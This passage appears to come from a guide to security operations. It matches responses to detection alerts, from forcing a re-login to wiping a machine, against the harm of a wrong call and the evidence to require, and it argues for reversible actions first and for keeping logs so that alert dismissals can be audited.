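| Recommendation | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Make the employee log in again | A minute's annoyance | A calibrated score |
| Isolate the employee's laptop | Lost work until someone reconnects it | A calibrated score, then a phone call while the laptop is offline |
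| Isolate a hospital server | Possible interruption of treatment | Log entries that a person has checked, and approval from whoever runs the server |
| Erase and reinstall a machine | Permanent loss of files and evidence | A full investigation and a copy of the disk |
| Dismiss the alert | An intruder who may go unnoticed for months | Searches that would probably have found an attack, and a chance of a later audit |

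The threshold for acting should also differ between machines, because the harm from a wrong decision differs. For the laptop, the threshold is still about 9%. If needlessly isolating the hospital server does 50 units of harm and leaving an intruder on it does 100, the server's threshold is 50/150, or about 33%.

Taking reversible actions first gives the analyst time to collect better evidence. If the tool suspects a stolen password, the SOC can end the employee's session and require a new login with a code from their phone. This test stops an intruder who has only the password, and an employee in a hotel can pass it within a minute.

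In practice, a dismissal can be reversed only if someone has a reason to reopen the alert and the logs still exist. A SOC that deletes its firewall records after 30 days can't properly audit a dismissal from two months ago, so it should keep the records behind automatic dismissals at least until the audit is finished.
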